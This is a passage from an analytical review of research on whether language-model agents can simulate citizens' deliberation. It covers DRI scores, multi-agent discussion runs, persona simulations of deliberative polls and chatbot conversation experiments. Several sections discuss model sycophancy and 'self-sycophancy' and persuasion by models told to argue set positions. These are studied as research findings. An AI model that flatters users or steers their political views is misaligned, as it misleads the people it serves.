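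Niemeyer and colleagues warn that scores from different studies are strictly comparable only when the survey is the same. The R package also contains two versions of the formula, "original" and "adjusted", and uses the adjusted one by default. There is no standard way to write the considerations either, which puts the comparability of results at risk, according to Flechtner's (2025) master's thesis, *Automatic generation of DRI Statements*. Researchers have traditionally drawn the considerations from long interviews and media coverage. Flechtner proposes having a language model draft them from news articles instead, and tries this for a Swiss citizens' assembly on health care costs. This would save a lot of work, but a survey written by one model might be a poor test of another, since both may have learned from shared training text to connect reasons to policies in the same way.

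The researchers are not independent of one another either. Niemeyer and Veri helped to develop the index. Veri also co-wrote the study of 54 models and was first examiner of the thesis, whose author later wrote *The Deliberative Deficit*. *Triage against the Machine*, a project page from the Centre for Democracy Studies Aarau (ZDA) in Switzerland, said in advance that models "may struggle to match human deliberative reasoning". The calculation leaves little room for bias, but researchers still choose the surveys, prompts and human groups, so a replication by outsiders would be valuable.

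### Groups of models in discussion

The index describes groups, so a group of models that talk to one another is a closer parallel to a citizens' assembly. *The Deliberative Deficit* analyses 1,980 runs with five model agents each. The runs used DelibSim, a simulation tool introduced in *Can LLMs deliberate?* The agents filled in a DRI survey, discussed the topic for two rounds in random order, and filled in the survey again. The 12 topics came from real citizens' assemblies, for which answers from 407 people were available.

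The runs covered 11 configurations. Most used a single model, such as GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5, in some cases with its reasoning feature switched on. Two configurations mixed models from different companies. Each configuration faced every topic five times under each of three conditions:

- Under the *survey-only* condition, the agents answered the survey twice with no discussion in between. This measures how much the score changes by itself.
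- Under the *basic* condition, the prompt told agents only that they were in a citizens' assembly and should deliberate.
- Under the *normative* condition, the prompt also asked them to give reasons, consider the common good, engage with the others' arguments, and avoid premature consensus.

The human figures in the table come from the same 12 assemblies, except those for discussion quality, which come from Europolis, a Europe-wide deliberative poll. The model figures are for the normative condition, but those for discussion quality also include the basic condition.

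| | Model groups | Human groups |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion quality (0–4) | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Gain in DRI | 0.029 | 0.099 |
| Spread of answers before discussion | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Spread of answers after discussion | 6.8 | 17.6 |

An automated scorer rated discussion quality on features such as respect and justification, and gave the models about the same scores as people. The models' scores also varied much less, with a standard deviation of about 0.13, compared with 0.43 for people.

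Discussion raised the models' DRI by 0.029 more than the survey-only condition did, which is about 30% of the human gain. This percentage is imprecise because the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.004 to 0.076 for the models' gain and from 0.026 to 0.196 for the human gain. Under the basic prompt, the models' gain was indistinguishable from zero.

A gain of 0.029 is also tiny for a group of five. If five agents give identical answers, except that one has swapped two neighbouring policies in a ranking of five, their DRI is 0.92. Undoing the swap raises it to 1, a gain nearly three times the study's average. With hundreds of runs, researchers can detect an average effect much smaller than that, but such an effect is little help in judging whether any particular discussion improved the group's reasoning.

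The gains differed greatly by topic. Groups gained about 0.24 on whether to replace a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, more than twice the average human gain. Their scores fell on Swiss health care reform and on begging in Uppsala, which was apparently the topic of the Swedish study in which people improved. *The Deliberative Deficit* concludes that discussion among models helps on practical local questions and fails on ethically contested ones. That may be right, but no single topic's effect survives correction for multiple tests, and the paper calls the topic results suggestive. The bridge is also not a clear example of a practical question, because one of the human viewpoints, as the paper reconstructs it, treats the old timber bridge as irreplaceable heritage and its replacement as "cultural erasure".

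### Did the agents already agree?

The spread in the table is the average distance between participants, with each participant's answers treated as a point in space. The five model agents started out about a third as far apart as people did. *The Deliberative Deficit* suggests that the agents started close together and made small gains because models learn from overlapping text and go through similar training afterwards, so they arrive with the shared understanding that people have to build by talking. The transcripts fit this account. Agents were polite, listed balanced considerations and built on each other's plans, but rarely defended incompatible positions.

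The first half of the explanation, that the agents start out alike, is well supported. It fits the Korean surveys in the previous section, where a model gave the same answer nearly every time to questions that divided the public. The claim that the agents already share a meta-consensus is harder to accept, because people with a meta-consensus disagree about policies and understand why. Five agents with almost the same answers have little disagreement to understand, yet they still score high on the index.

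The R package contains a test that could tell these situations apart. It shuffles the data many times, recomputing the DRI each time, to check whether the link between considerations and policies in a group is stronger than chance would produce. If Ann, Ben and Cal swapped policy rankings at random, their score would usually fall, because Cal's ranking only makes sense with Cal's reasons. Swapping rankings among three copies of Ann would change nothing, so a group of near-identical agents should have a high DRI that is no better than chance.

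Near-identical agents also have little room to improve. A group that starts at 0.95 can't gain 0.099, however well it deliberates, so a gain is informative only alongside the starting score. It would be fairer to compare model groups with human groups that started from similar scores.

The models also don't seem to share the understanding that deliberators reach, even if they agree with one another on how reasons lead to policies. In the study by Kreia Umbelino and Veri, the average model fitted poorly with people who had deliberated on the same topic.

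Some of the similarity comes from the set-up. The agents ran at temperature zero, so five copies of one model with the same prompt will give almost the same first answers. A higher temperature would spread the answers out, but the variation would be random and wouldn't represent different interests or experience. The groups that mixed models from different companies are a better test because their agents do differ. Their diversity started at about 9.5, which is higher than in the other groups but only half that of people, so temperature can't explain most of the shortfall.

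Even modest differences between models can be useful when a question has a right answer. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google discussed estimates, expert evaluations, forecasts and possible malicious behaviour by another AI agent. Discussion improved the group's judgement more than combining their separate answers did, provided that the models came from different families. One model can catch another's mistake on such tasks. A group deciding whether to allow begging in a city centre would need members with different preferences, and models from different companies may not differ much in that respect.

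*The Deliberative Deficit* also finds that models' answers drifted apart during discussion, while people's moved closer together. This finding is weaker than the one about starting diversity. The models' spread rose by 0.26 under the normative prompt and 0.37 under the basic one, or 4% to 6% of its starting value, while the human spread fell by about 6%. Models that start with nearly identical answers can hardly move closer, so nearly any change will push them apart. Showing that discussion caused the drift would require subtracting the drift in the survey-only runs. Part of the human fall may likewise come from answering the same survey twice, as among the control groups that Goyal and colleagues studied.

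The agents also had much less preparation and discussion than the people in the assemblies. They had two rounds of discussion, and their prompts contained no briefing material and no experts to question. They were given rules for good discussion, which was less effective preparation in Niemeyer and colleagues' forums than having participants write their own. Before the second survey, the prompt showed each agent its earlier answers and asked it to update them, which may have kept the new answers close to the old ones. The human gain is therefore a demanding benchmark, and a longer, better-informed simulation might do better. The Korean simulations in the next section use debate controls to separate the effect of discussion from changes that would happen anyway.

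### Giving the agents different views

A pilot in *The Deliberative Deficit* supplied the diversity that models may lack by giving them viewpoints from real assemblies on energy, the Fremantle bridge and Swiss health care. The pilot sorted participants on each topic into five clusters by how they had rated the considerations before deliberating. A model then described each cluster's viewpoint without demographic details, and a second model had to infer from the description which considerations the cluster cared about most. Descriptions that failed this check were rewritten, and each took about six attempts on average. The pilot then ran 60 discussions with two models, giving each of the five agents in a group a different viewpoint.

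With personas, the agents' starting spread rose from 7.5 to 27.7, well above the average of 18.8 for people. But their DRI did not improve; the estimated effect of the personas was −0.058 and not statistically significant. When people deliberate, they agree more on both considerations and policies, with the larger increase on policies. The agents' agreement on considerations rose by 0.066, but their agreement on policies did not change.

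The paper interprets this as a sign that the agents adjusted their reasons to fit their policies, the opposite of what deliberation should do. But that would have made their reasons and policies fit together better, and the DRI would have risen. In the pilot, the agents' reasons grew more alike while their policy rankings stayed as far apart as before.

The pilot is also too small to settle whether diverse agents can deliberate. Its p-value of 0.456 implies a 95% range of roughly −0.21 to 0.09 for the effect on DRI. That range only just excludes a gain as large as the average human one, and it does not rule out a smaller gain.

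The personas were more extreme than the people they were based on, and small clusters got as much representation as large ones. Each description used the five considerations on which a cluster differed most from the average, and the prompt described them all as "very high" or "very low". One Swiss cluster was only 0.64 standard deviations above average on whether more households needed help with insurance premiums, but its prompt still said "very high". On energy, the clusters contained 14, 10, 2, 2 and 1 people, so three of the five agents represented only 5 of the 29 participants. This made the agents more divided than the assembly was, and probably harder to reconcile.

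The instructions may also have kept the agents from changing their minds. The prompt told each agent to adopt its viewpoint "consistently in both survey responses and deliberation contributions". Citizens' assemblies, by contrast, ask people to listen to one another and reconsider their views.

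## When models play real participants, do they match the survey before, the survey after, or neither?

Models mostly match neither survey. In two studies, models played people surveyed for a deliberative poll, and the initial gap between simulated and real participants was usually larger than the real participants' change between surveys. Some simulated groups were closer to the last survey than to the first before they had read or discussed anything. One simulated group moved closer to the last survey by changing in the opposite direction from the real participants.

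Wali and Tayyab used the 2019 Dallas poll, and Jang and colleagues used the 2017 Shin-Kori poll on two unfinished nuclear reactors. Wali and Tayyab set out to compare changes in opinion rather than positions, but they published enough averages to show where two of their models fall relative to the surveys before and after deliberation.

### Views of the other side after a briefing

GPT-5.1 answered 72 questions as each of the 526 Dallas participants: 47 policy proposals, nine factual claims, seven statements of values, four questions about political self-confidence and five statements about "those people". Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 20 questions as each of the 526. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 each answered 20 questions as 100 participants. In the main runs, the models answered without reasoning first.

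The main result concerns five statements about "those people", a phrase Wali and Tayyab take to mean the opposing party. Four are hostile (for example, that those people are not thinking clearly) and one is favourable. The table shows how far the average rating moved on the 0–10 scale. A negative number is meant to show falling hostility.

| | Average change |
|---|---|
| Dallas participants | −0.21 |
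| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

Wali and Tayyab call GPT-5.1's rise a reversal, the three large falls overshoot, and DeepSeek's lack of movement rigidity.

The paper's figure for people's change in hostility is too small because it averages five statements without reversing the sign of the favourable one, where agreement shows less hostility. People's agreement with that statement rose by 1.01 points, which cancelled about half of their total fall in agreement with the four hostile ones. With the sign reversed, people's hostility fell by 0.62 points and Gemini's by 1.31, while GPT-5.1's rose by 0.53. GPT-5.1 still moves in the wrong direction, but Gemini's change is about twice people's instead of 6.5 times. The same error affects the paper's other multiples, including the 5.7 for Gemini when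 it reasoned step by step. Correcting them would require averages for each statement, which the paper gives only for GPT-5.1 and Gemini in their main runs.

Wali and Tayyab acknowledge that their personas only read a text, while the real participants spent a weekend talking with people from the other party. Information without discussion hardly changed people's minds in the New Haven and Tanzanian experiments, so DeepSeek's shift of +0.02 may be close to how far the briefing alone would have moved the average participant. But DeepSeek's individual personas were still far too stable. On these statements, 97% of their answers changed by less than a point, compared with 25% of people's.

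An exploratory run made the setup slightly more like the real event by also showing personas short statements from other simulated participants. Both models' personas became friendlier to the other side than after the briefing alone. GPT-5.1's average change fell from +0.50 to +0.17, but Gemini's grew to nearly four points on a 0–10 scale, 18 times the average human change.

The personas also didn't track the individuals they imitated. When both a GPT-5.1 persona and its real counterpart changed their answers, the average persona moved the opposite way 52.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Wali and Tayyab read the spread of reversals across personas as a sign that no single subgroup caused them, which seems right. But the same figures suggest that which way a persona moved predicts almost nothing about which way the person did.

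### Where the personas started

The starting ratings matter as much as the changes, so the table gives the average rating before and after deliberation for people and for the two models with complete figures.

| Statement about "those people" | Dallas participants | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't know enough | 5.97 → 5.96 | 4.75 → 6.03 | 6.22 → 5.03 |
| They believe untrue things | 7.67 → 7.37 | 4.47 → 4.93 | 5.73 → 3.37 |
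| They aren't thinking clearly | 6.03 → 4.61 | 5.54 → 5.71 | 6.87 → 3.63 |
| They have good reasons, but the other side has better ones | 5.02 → 6.02 | 7.59 → 7.51 | 5.54 → 5.43 |
| They look out for their own interests | 7.52 → 7.17 | 7.16 → 7.83 | 7.69 → 7.82 |

Before reading anything, GPT-5.1's personas rated the first statement 1.2 points lower than people had in their first survey, and the second 3.2 points lower. Those gaps are about 6 and 15 times the average human shift of 0.21 points. After deliberation, people's ratings fell by 0.01 points on the first statement and 0.30 on the second, so GPT-5.1's initial ratings were slightly closer to the second survey than the first, but far below both.

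The position index and the off-line distance summarise all five statements. An index of 0 matches people's first survey, and an index of 1 matches their last. The distances below are the typical gap per statement, in points. On the same measure, people's first and last surveys are 0.80 points apart.

| | Distance from first survey | Distance from last survey | Position index | Off-line distance |
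|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 before the briefing | 1.93 | 1.63 | 1.35 | 1.60 |
| GPT-5.1 after the briefing | 1.67 | 1.40 | 1.13 | 1.40 |
| Gemini before the briefing | 0.98 | 1.29 | −0.05 | 0.98 |
| Gemini after the briefing | 2.25 | 1.93 | 1.55 | 1.88 |

Gemini's personas started nearer the first survey and finished nearer the last, as they would in a successful simulation. They moved in the right direction, but so far that they ended further from the last survey than they began. GPT-5.1's personas were nearer the last survey throughout. They started with far too little hostility and then gained some, so their supposed reversal brought them closer to the last survey. The direction of a model's change therefore doesn't show whether it got closer to deliberated opinion.

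These numbers rest on too little data to rank the two models. Two of the five statements account for more than 90% of the human movement that the index uses, and all five concern feelings about opponents, not policy. Wali and Tayyab have released their response data, so a researcher could run the same calculation for GPT-5.1 on the 47 policy proposals.

Wali and Tayyab aren't worried that personas and people start from different ratings, because they subtract each persona's first answer from its second. Subtracting removes a constant error, but not the effect of the starting point on later movement. Hostility can fall further among people who rate an accusation 7.67 than among personas who rate it 4.47.

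### Stereotypes or side effects of the prompt?

One control replaced the briefing with Wikipedia articles on pasta, gardening or chess, and hostility fell by 0.75 points in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. Wali and Tayyab conclude that political content triggers GPT-5.1's reversal. The comparison supports them, since GPT-5.1's change switched direction while the personas and questions stayed the same.

The control also reveals a problem with the baseline. An article on pasta gives nobody a reason to think better of their opponents, so the 0.75-point fall must come from putting a long text before the question. Subtracting that fall, as one would subtract a control group's shift in a deliberative poll, leaves an effect of +1.25 for GPT-5.1 and −0.61 for Gemini, less than half of Gemini's original figure. It is also odd that both models shifted by the same amount to two decimal places when they otherwise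 behave so differently, and someone should check the result.

Another test named the parties, so a Republican persona rated statements about Democrats and then the same statements about Republicans. It excluded the 200 independents, who have no obvious opposing party.

| Average change after the briefing | About the other party | About one's own party |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | +0.24 | −1.09 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.34 | +0.42 |

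Wali and Tayyab attribute the pattern to "self-sycophancy". Sycophancy usually means a model's tendency to agree with its user, but here, they argue, the model follows its own stereotype of the persona instead of reasoning from the briefing. On their account, GPT-5.1 follows a stereotype of partisans who dislike the other side, and Gemini follows one of partisans who favour their own.

This account fits GPT-5.1, whose personas grew harsher on the other party and much softer on their own, but it fits Gemini badly. Most of the statements are accusations, so a rise of 0.42 suggests that Gemini's personas became more critical of their own party. Much stronger agreement with the favourable statement after reading could also explain the rise, but the paper doesn't report answers to each statement separately. The Dallas survey has no matching questions about people's own party, so nobody knows how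 real participants would have changed.

Wording also affected the size of the shift: GPT-5.1's Democratic and Republican personas moved by about +0.39 on average with the original "those people", compared with +0.24 when the statements named the party. The independent personas had the largest reversal, +0.69, and it is unclear whom "those people" refers to in their case.

GPT-5.1 moved in the opposite direction from people on 12 of 47 policy proposals, compared with four of the five statements about opponents. The difference between these rates isn't statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests, and on one of the four statements people moved by only 0.01, which is barely a change in either direction. GPT-5.1's personas also changed their policy ratings less than people did, moving by less than two points in 92% of cases, compared with 52% for people.

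Wali and Tayyab ruled out several other explanations. Raising Gemini's temperature slightly enlarged its shift, and GPT-5.1's reversal appeared among men and women and in every age, race and income group. But they accept that observing a model's behaviour from outside can't distinguish a stereotype from associations the model picked up in training. For someone who wants to use such personas, the cause matters less than the fact that no prompt Wali and Tayyab tried corrected both the direction and the size of the shift.

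### The Shin-Kori panel

Jang and colleagues tested six newer models on a whole poll, from the recruitment survey to the end of the final forum. For each model, they built 498 agents from records that the Korean committee had released from the first survey. They chose the records so that their mix of opinion, sex and age matched the panel's. Each agent's profile gave the person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion on the reactors, which the model had to supply.

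The agents answered the question, read a summary of about 340 Korean characters for each side, answered again, and then debated in groups of six for three rounds. The real panel had a month to study the issue and three days with experts.

The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming construction among those who chose a side. The last two columns come from a version of the question that also let agents reserve judgement.

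| | Resume, first survey | Resume, after study | Resume, after discussion | Undecided, first survey | Undecided, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | 35.8 | 3.3 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 67 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 37 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 20 | 2 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 46 | 27 |
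| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 31 | 7 |

In their first answers, GPT-6-luna and Qwen were nearer the panel's last survey, and the other four models were nearer its first. This split means very little because the panel moved only about two points between the surveys, so any model above 58.1% counts as nearer the last one, including Qwen at 89%. The first survey's 57.0% also comes from only about 300 people who had taken a side, and a different random panel could easily have come out three points higher or lower. Claude-Haiku-5.5 is the only model whose gap from the first survey could plausibly be due to chance.

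The models then moved away from the panel. Reading the summaries lowered support for resuming in five of the six models, while the panel's support rose slightly over its month of study. After the debates, all six models had a majority for halting, which the panel had rejected, although GPT-4.1-mini's majority was nearly a tie. The models started up to 60 points apart and finished within 19 points of one another.

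The biggest change in the real panel was a drop in the share of people without an opinion. Support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57% of the whole panel, and support for halting rose from about 28% to 39%. Indecision also fell in all six models, and Qwen and GPT-4.1-mini started and finished within about six points of the panel's undecided share. But every model's final split between resuming, halting and undecided was off by 13 to 29 percentage points, compared with about three expected from sampling error alone.

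Where two groups of real respondents differed by more than five points, the agents put them in the right order in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons, much better than the personas did in the Korean national surveys. It probably helped that the agents' profiles included each respondent's party, which the personas in those surveys lacked. Even so, the agents in a given group were on average 10 to 32 points away from its real members.

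### Did the models remember the result?

All six models contain information about how the Shin-Kori panel voted. To see whether this affected the simulation, Jang and colleagues reran it with the reactors renamed "Garam units 1 and 2", the date removed, and the names of nearby places disguised. No model's final share moved more than two points closer to the panel's, and three moved further away. The researchers conclude that information about the outcome doesn't explain the mismatch, which seems correct for the final answers.

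The models may have relied partly on memory for their first answers. Under the invented name, GPT-6-luna's initial support for resuming fell from 69.5% to 43.2%, Claude-Haiku's from 51.4% to 34.1%, GPT-4.1-mini's from 43.2% to 27.7% and DeepSeek's from 28.7% to 14.5%. Repeating the survey with the real name moved these figures by only a few points, so noise can't account for the drops. The real name may have reminded the models that Koreans had backed the reactors. If so, part of Claude-Haiku's apparent match with the first survey came from what it had read about the poll.

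The test can't settle this, because the real name also has other associations, such as what people in the region thought of the plant. The disguised summaries still mentioned Fukushima, the 2016 Gyeongju earthquake and the exact construction costs, so a model might recognise the case.

### Debating with others and talking to oneself

When agents in a simulated debate exchange reasons and some change sides, the debate looks like deliberation. Jang and colleagues tested whether the exchange caused the changes. In their *sealed monologue* condition, an agent speaks for three rounds but sees only its own earlier turns. In the *restated* condition, they use the prompt to tell each agent, before its first turn, which side its real counterpart took in the first survey, unless that person was undecided.

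| Final share for resuming (real panel: 59.2) | Debate | Sealed monologue | Debate, side restated | Debate, invented plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | 44.2 | 45.8 | 51.4 | 37.3 |
| GPT-6-luna | 45.0 | 47.6 | 52.8 | 18.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.1 | 47.8 | 53.8 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 30.6 | 27.9 | 43.2 | 30.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 51.8 | 20.3 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 43.0 | 48.6 | 52.8 | 43.2 |

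For four of the six models, the debate and the monologue ended within three points of each other. For the other two, Claude-Haiku and Qwen, the monologue agents finished closer to the panel.

Restating each participant's side from the first survey in the prompt brought every model closer to the panel, but for a trivial reason. That side conflicted with the agent's own answer after the summaries in 30% to 49% of cases, and 88% to 100% of those agents ended on the side they had been given. Restating the side therefore copied the first survey's answers into the simulation, and these also resembled the last survey's answers because the panel barely moved.

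The same controls gave similar results in debates on the Korean policy questions, which started with three agents on each side. Agents changed sides in 41% to 50% of cases when debating and in 39% to 44% when talking to themselves. Asking again without any debate or self-talk changed 16% of GPT-6-sol's answers. Restating each agent's own answer in one line cut its rate of changing sides from 48% to zero.

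Peers did have some effect. For GPT-6-sol, the outcome of a group's debate differed from that of its monologue by about a third of an agent more than two runs of the same monologue differed from each other, mostly on the one question that had divided the personas.

This would be hard to detect by reading the transcripts. Two other models scored the debates for justification, respect and engagement with earlier points, and groups in which nobody changed sides scored as well as the others or better.

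Jang and colleagues also tested how much the speaker matters by showing each agent one argument against its position and varying only the label that said who made it. Among GPT-6-sol's agents, 93% switched sides when the argument was labelled as their own previous turn, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was attributed to an expert, and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. The participant label produced the fewest switches in five of the six models. The 75% figure also suggests that GPT-6-sol's agents hold their starting positions weakly, since a single unlabelled argument changed most of them. Human deliberators seem to respond differently to other participants. In the college poll that Goyal and colleagues analysed, opinions shifted towards what group members said, even among people who had stayed silent.

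### What simulated debaters drift towards

If agents change sides without hearing anyone, the cause must lie in the model, and the usual explanation is its default view. According to Jang and colleagues, a 2024 study by Taubenfeld and colleagues found that simulated partisans drift towards the model's stance whatever persona they have. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, measured this effect separately from the other speaker's influence.

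They had pairs of agents argue for five rounds about 12 statements, such as whether abortion should be legal or pizza is better than sushi. The agents started from assigned opinions between −2 (strong disagreement) and +2 (strong agreement). In its simplest form, their model of an agent's change after one round is:

change = α × (partner's opinion − own opinion) + β × (pull point − own opinion)

Here α is the partner's influence, β is the strength of the pull, and the pull point is a position estimated for each topic. The full model lets both effects fade over the rounds and adds terms for a habit of agreeing with any statement and for a pull towards the first opinion voiced.

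When two agents already agree, only the pull term moves them. Suppose both start at −2, the pull point is +1 and β is 0.3. The partner's term is zero because there is no disagreement, but each agent still moves 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 towards +1. Two people who both strongly opposed something would have no such reason to soften.

Across the six models tested, the pull was the best single predictor of opinion change, and the pull point was generally near the answer the model gave with no assigned opinion. The partner's influence tended to exceed the pull in GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, the two most capable models. Brockers and colleagues caution that this is partly because those two models' opinions changed so little. The study had no human conversations for comparison, and its agents had opinions but no demographic profiles.

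Jang and colleagues found that, on six of seven Korean questions, GPT-6-sol's debates ended in about the same place whether the agents began all on one side, all on the other or evenly split. That place wasn't always the model's default opinion. Without a persona, GPT-6-sol almost never put preparing for floods ahead of renewables, but nearly all the agents in its debates came to that view. On climate technology, it always chose solar and wind without a persona, but most agents ended up favouring recycling. In both cases, the debates ended near the answer that most personas had already given in private. So we can't reliably infer the outcome of a simulated debate from the model's default opinion, or the reverse.

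### Would fuller profiles help?

The personas in both studies were brief demographic descriptions, which can't capture disagreement among people with similar demographics. A model given more information about each person might do better.

*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gave its agents much more information about the people they played. The study recruited 2,832 Americans for online groups of four, each discussing one of 107 contested statements, and kept the 697 groups (2,788 people) in which all four members finished and gave usable answers. Participants privately rated their agreement from 1 to 6 and explained it, chatted with each of the other three in turn, and rated the statement again. Each simulated "twin" received its person's demographics, first rating, explanation and first public post. The twins therefore matched the survey before discussion by design, and the study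 tested whether they would change as people did.

The twins converged more than the people they were modeled on. Among people, the typical spread of private opinion within a group fell by 0.10 points, about as slight, relative to the length of the scale, as the narrowing in the 21 pooled deliberative polls. Among twins run on Llama-3.1-8B, it fell by 0.34. In one example, a participant who distrusted the mainstream news stayed at 1 throughout, while the twin wrote that it had changed its mind and finished at 6. The personas built from real participants' answers in *The Deliberative Deficit* had the opposite problem. They stayed apart on policy, and they didn't reproduce the human pattern either.

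Chuang and colleagues link the convergence to oversensitivity, because the twins moved towards their partners' opinions more strongly than people did. That seems to conflict with the Korean agents, who discounted their peers. But the twins may be drifting towards the middle by themselves. A twin that starts at 1 will usually meet partners with higher ratings, so this drift would look like following them. A monologue condition, with no input from partners, would distinguish drift from peer influence, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

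Training on real conversations helped. After Chuang and colleagues trained the Llama model to predict what people had written, the spread of its twins' private opinions fell by only 0.06, much closer to the human figure. The improvement held for topics absent from the training data, though errors in individual changes remained. The sessions lasted half an hour and had no briefings or experts, so the result shows that a model can learn how far people move in a short chat, which is much less than they move in a weekend of deliberation.

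## Do conversations with models move people the way deliberation does?

Conversations with models move people in some of the ways deliberation does. When Americans discussed a policy topic with a chatbot for about ten minutes, their average opinions shifted across proposals in a pattern similar to that of people who had deliberated on the same proposals. But the chats did not bring people's answers closer together or narrow the gap between the parties, as deliberation did. This evidence comes mainly from *DeliberationBench*, and we can infer little from it about models' own answers.

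### The experiment

Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They randomly assigned each person one of 12 topics and one of six widely used models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Participants rated the proposals on their topic before and after chatting with the model.

Three-quarters of them discussed the topic with a model, sending 6.6 messages on average. The text box already held an editable opening message asking the model to be a discussion partner. To preserve the models' default behavior, the researchers gave them only one hidden instruction, which was not to disclose their name or company. The other quarter, the control group, chatted with a model about travel.

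Of the 65 proposals, 29 concern American policy on taxes, benefits, energy and voting. The other 36 come from the Meta forum and concern chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues left out issues where the facts had changed since the polls, including immigration, so the benchmark lacks the Dallas proposals on refugees and DACA, on which Republicans' opinions had shifted a lot.

### What matched

For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change among people who discussed it with a model to the average change in the original poll. The two were positively associated for the American policy proposals (p = 0.02) and for the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). The control group showed no sign of an association for either set (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26).

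The paper plots the correlations but does not print their values. If the tests counted every proposal as an independent case, the p-values would imply correlations of a little over 0.4, so the polls' shifts would account for less than a fifth of the variation in the chats' shifts. Hewitt and colleagues point out that noise in both datasets makes the measured correlations weaker than the true ones. But the proposals are not really independent. Three are about ranked-choice voting, for local, state and congressional elections, and three are about ending emissions from coal, oil and gas. With only six policy topics, a difference between one or two topics and the rest could produce much of the correlation.

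A positive correlation also doesn't guarantee that people moved in the same direction. Suppose deliberators moved by −1, 0 and +1 on three proposals and chat users moved by +0.1, +0.2 and +0.3. The correlation is 1, yet on the first proposal deliberators became more opposed and chat users slightly more supportive. Kroner Dale and colleagues write that users' views tended to shift in the same direction as deliberators'. A count of the proposals on which both groups moved in the same direction would support that claim better than the p-values do.

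Users' ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points on the American policy proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot proposals, ignoring direction. In the 21 pooled deliberative polls, the average participant moved by about 2 points. All these averages include some change that occurs because people answer the same question inconsistently when asked twice. About 44% of users said the chat had changed their views.

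It is unclear how long these changes lasted, because Hewitt and colleagues report only ratings from straight after the chat. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that, in one of its experiments with British adults, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. But its models were instructed to argue for a set position and had larger effects than the default models in *DeliberationBench*.

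Hewitt and colleagues conclude that discussing the topic caused the shifts, rather than chatting with a model in general or thinking about the issue independently. The control group's chats about travel are good evidence against the first alternative but not the second, because they gave people something else to think about. A control group that wrote about the topic without a model would test the second better. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) used one in a different experiment, where people who argued their own side against a model softened their views more than people who wrote an essay without one.

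The six models had very similar effects. Their influence differed significantly only on emissions targets, and not after correction for multiple tests. But each model discussed each topic with only about 43 people, so the experiment could have detected only large differences. Users did find DeepSeek accurate, compelling and enjoyable, though, and rated GPT-5 lower on most of these.

Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to test future models cheaply by simulating the users and running a human experiment only when the simulation gives an unusual result. They intend to validate the simulation against human data first, which is important because Wali and Tayyab's simulated voters moved in the opposite direction from their real counterparts about half the time.

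Three limits apply to the match itself:

- **The sample is American.** The benchmark uses only the American participants in the Meta forum.
- **The polls are ageing.** Both the facts and public attitudes may have changed since they took place. This seems more likely to hide a resemblance than to create one, since there is no obvious reason why outdated shifts would line up with new ones.
- **Half of the topics are about chatbots.** A person deciding whether chatbots should be humanlike was talking to one at the time, and the model was discussing its own design. The result for American policy doesn't depend on these topics, because Hewitt and colleagues tested the two sets separately.

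### What did not match

People's ratings were more spread out after the chats. The standard deviation rose by 0.11 points on the American policy proposals and by 0.10 on the chatbot proposals, whereas Hewitt and colleagues report that it fell by 0.13 in the original polling data. That fall is the same size as the average narrowing within discussion groups in the 21 pooled polls, once both are on a 0–10 scale.

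The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican fell by 0.31 points in the polls (p = 0.02). In the chats it did not change detectably (+0.03, p = 0.71). Hewitt and colleagues did not preregister this second analysis.

The spread of users' ratings rose significantly from before the chat to after it (p < 0.01), but the rise was not significantly different from the change in the control group (p = 0.07). There is therefore no evidence here that discussing a topic with a model brings people's views closer together, and it remains unclear whether it moves them further apart.

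The human figure has a similar weakness. It is a before-and-after difference, so part of the fall of 0.13 may come from answering the survey twice, as it did among the controls that Goyal and colleagues studied. Subtracting the control groups' changes from both figures would make the comparison fairer.

The spread of opinions can also rise for harmless reasons. Two people who rate investment in hydrogen fuel 5 because they have never thought about it may leave their chats at 7 and 3. Each now has an opinion, and the standard deviation has gone up. This is more likely in chats than in discussion groups because members of a group hear the same arguments, whereas each chat user's conversation follows their own questions.

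### Is flattery the reason?

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain the difference. A flattering model would make supporters more supportive and opponents more opposed, while a human group contains people who disagree. They note that they did not test this.

Something besides flattery must have varied with the proposal in these chats, because the researchers found that users' shifts stayed correlated with the polls' shifts within groups defined by party or by initial attitude. If models only flattered, supporters would become more supportive of every proposal, whatever deliberators had done. For the American policy proposals, however, the researchers could check the correlation only within parties, because the polls' results for other groups are unpublished.

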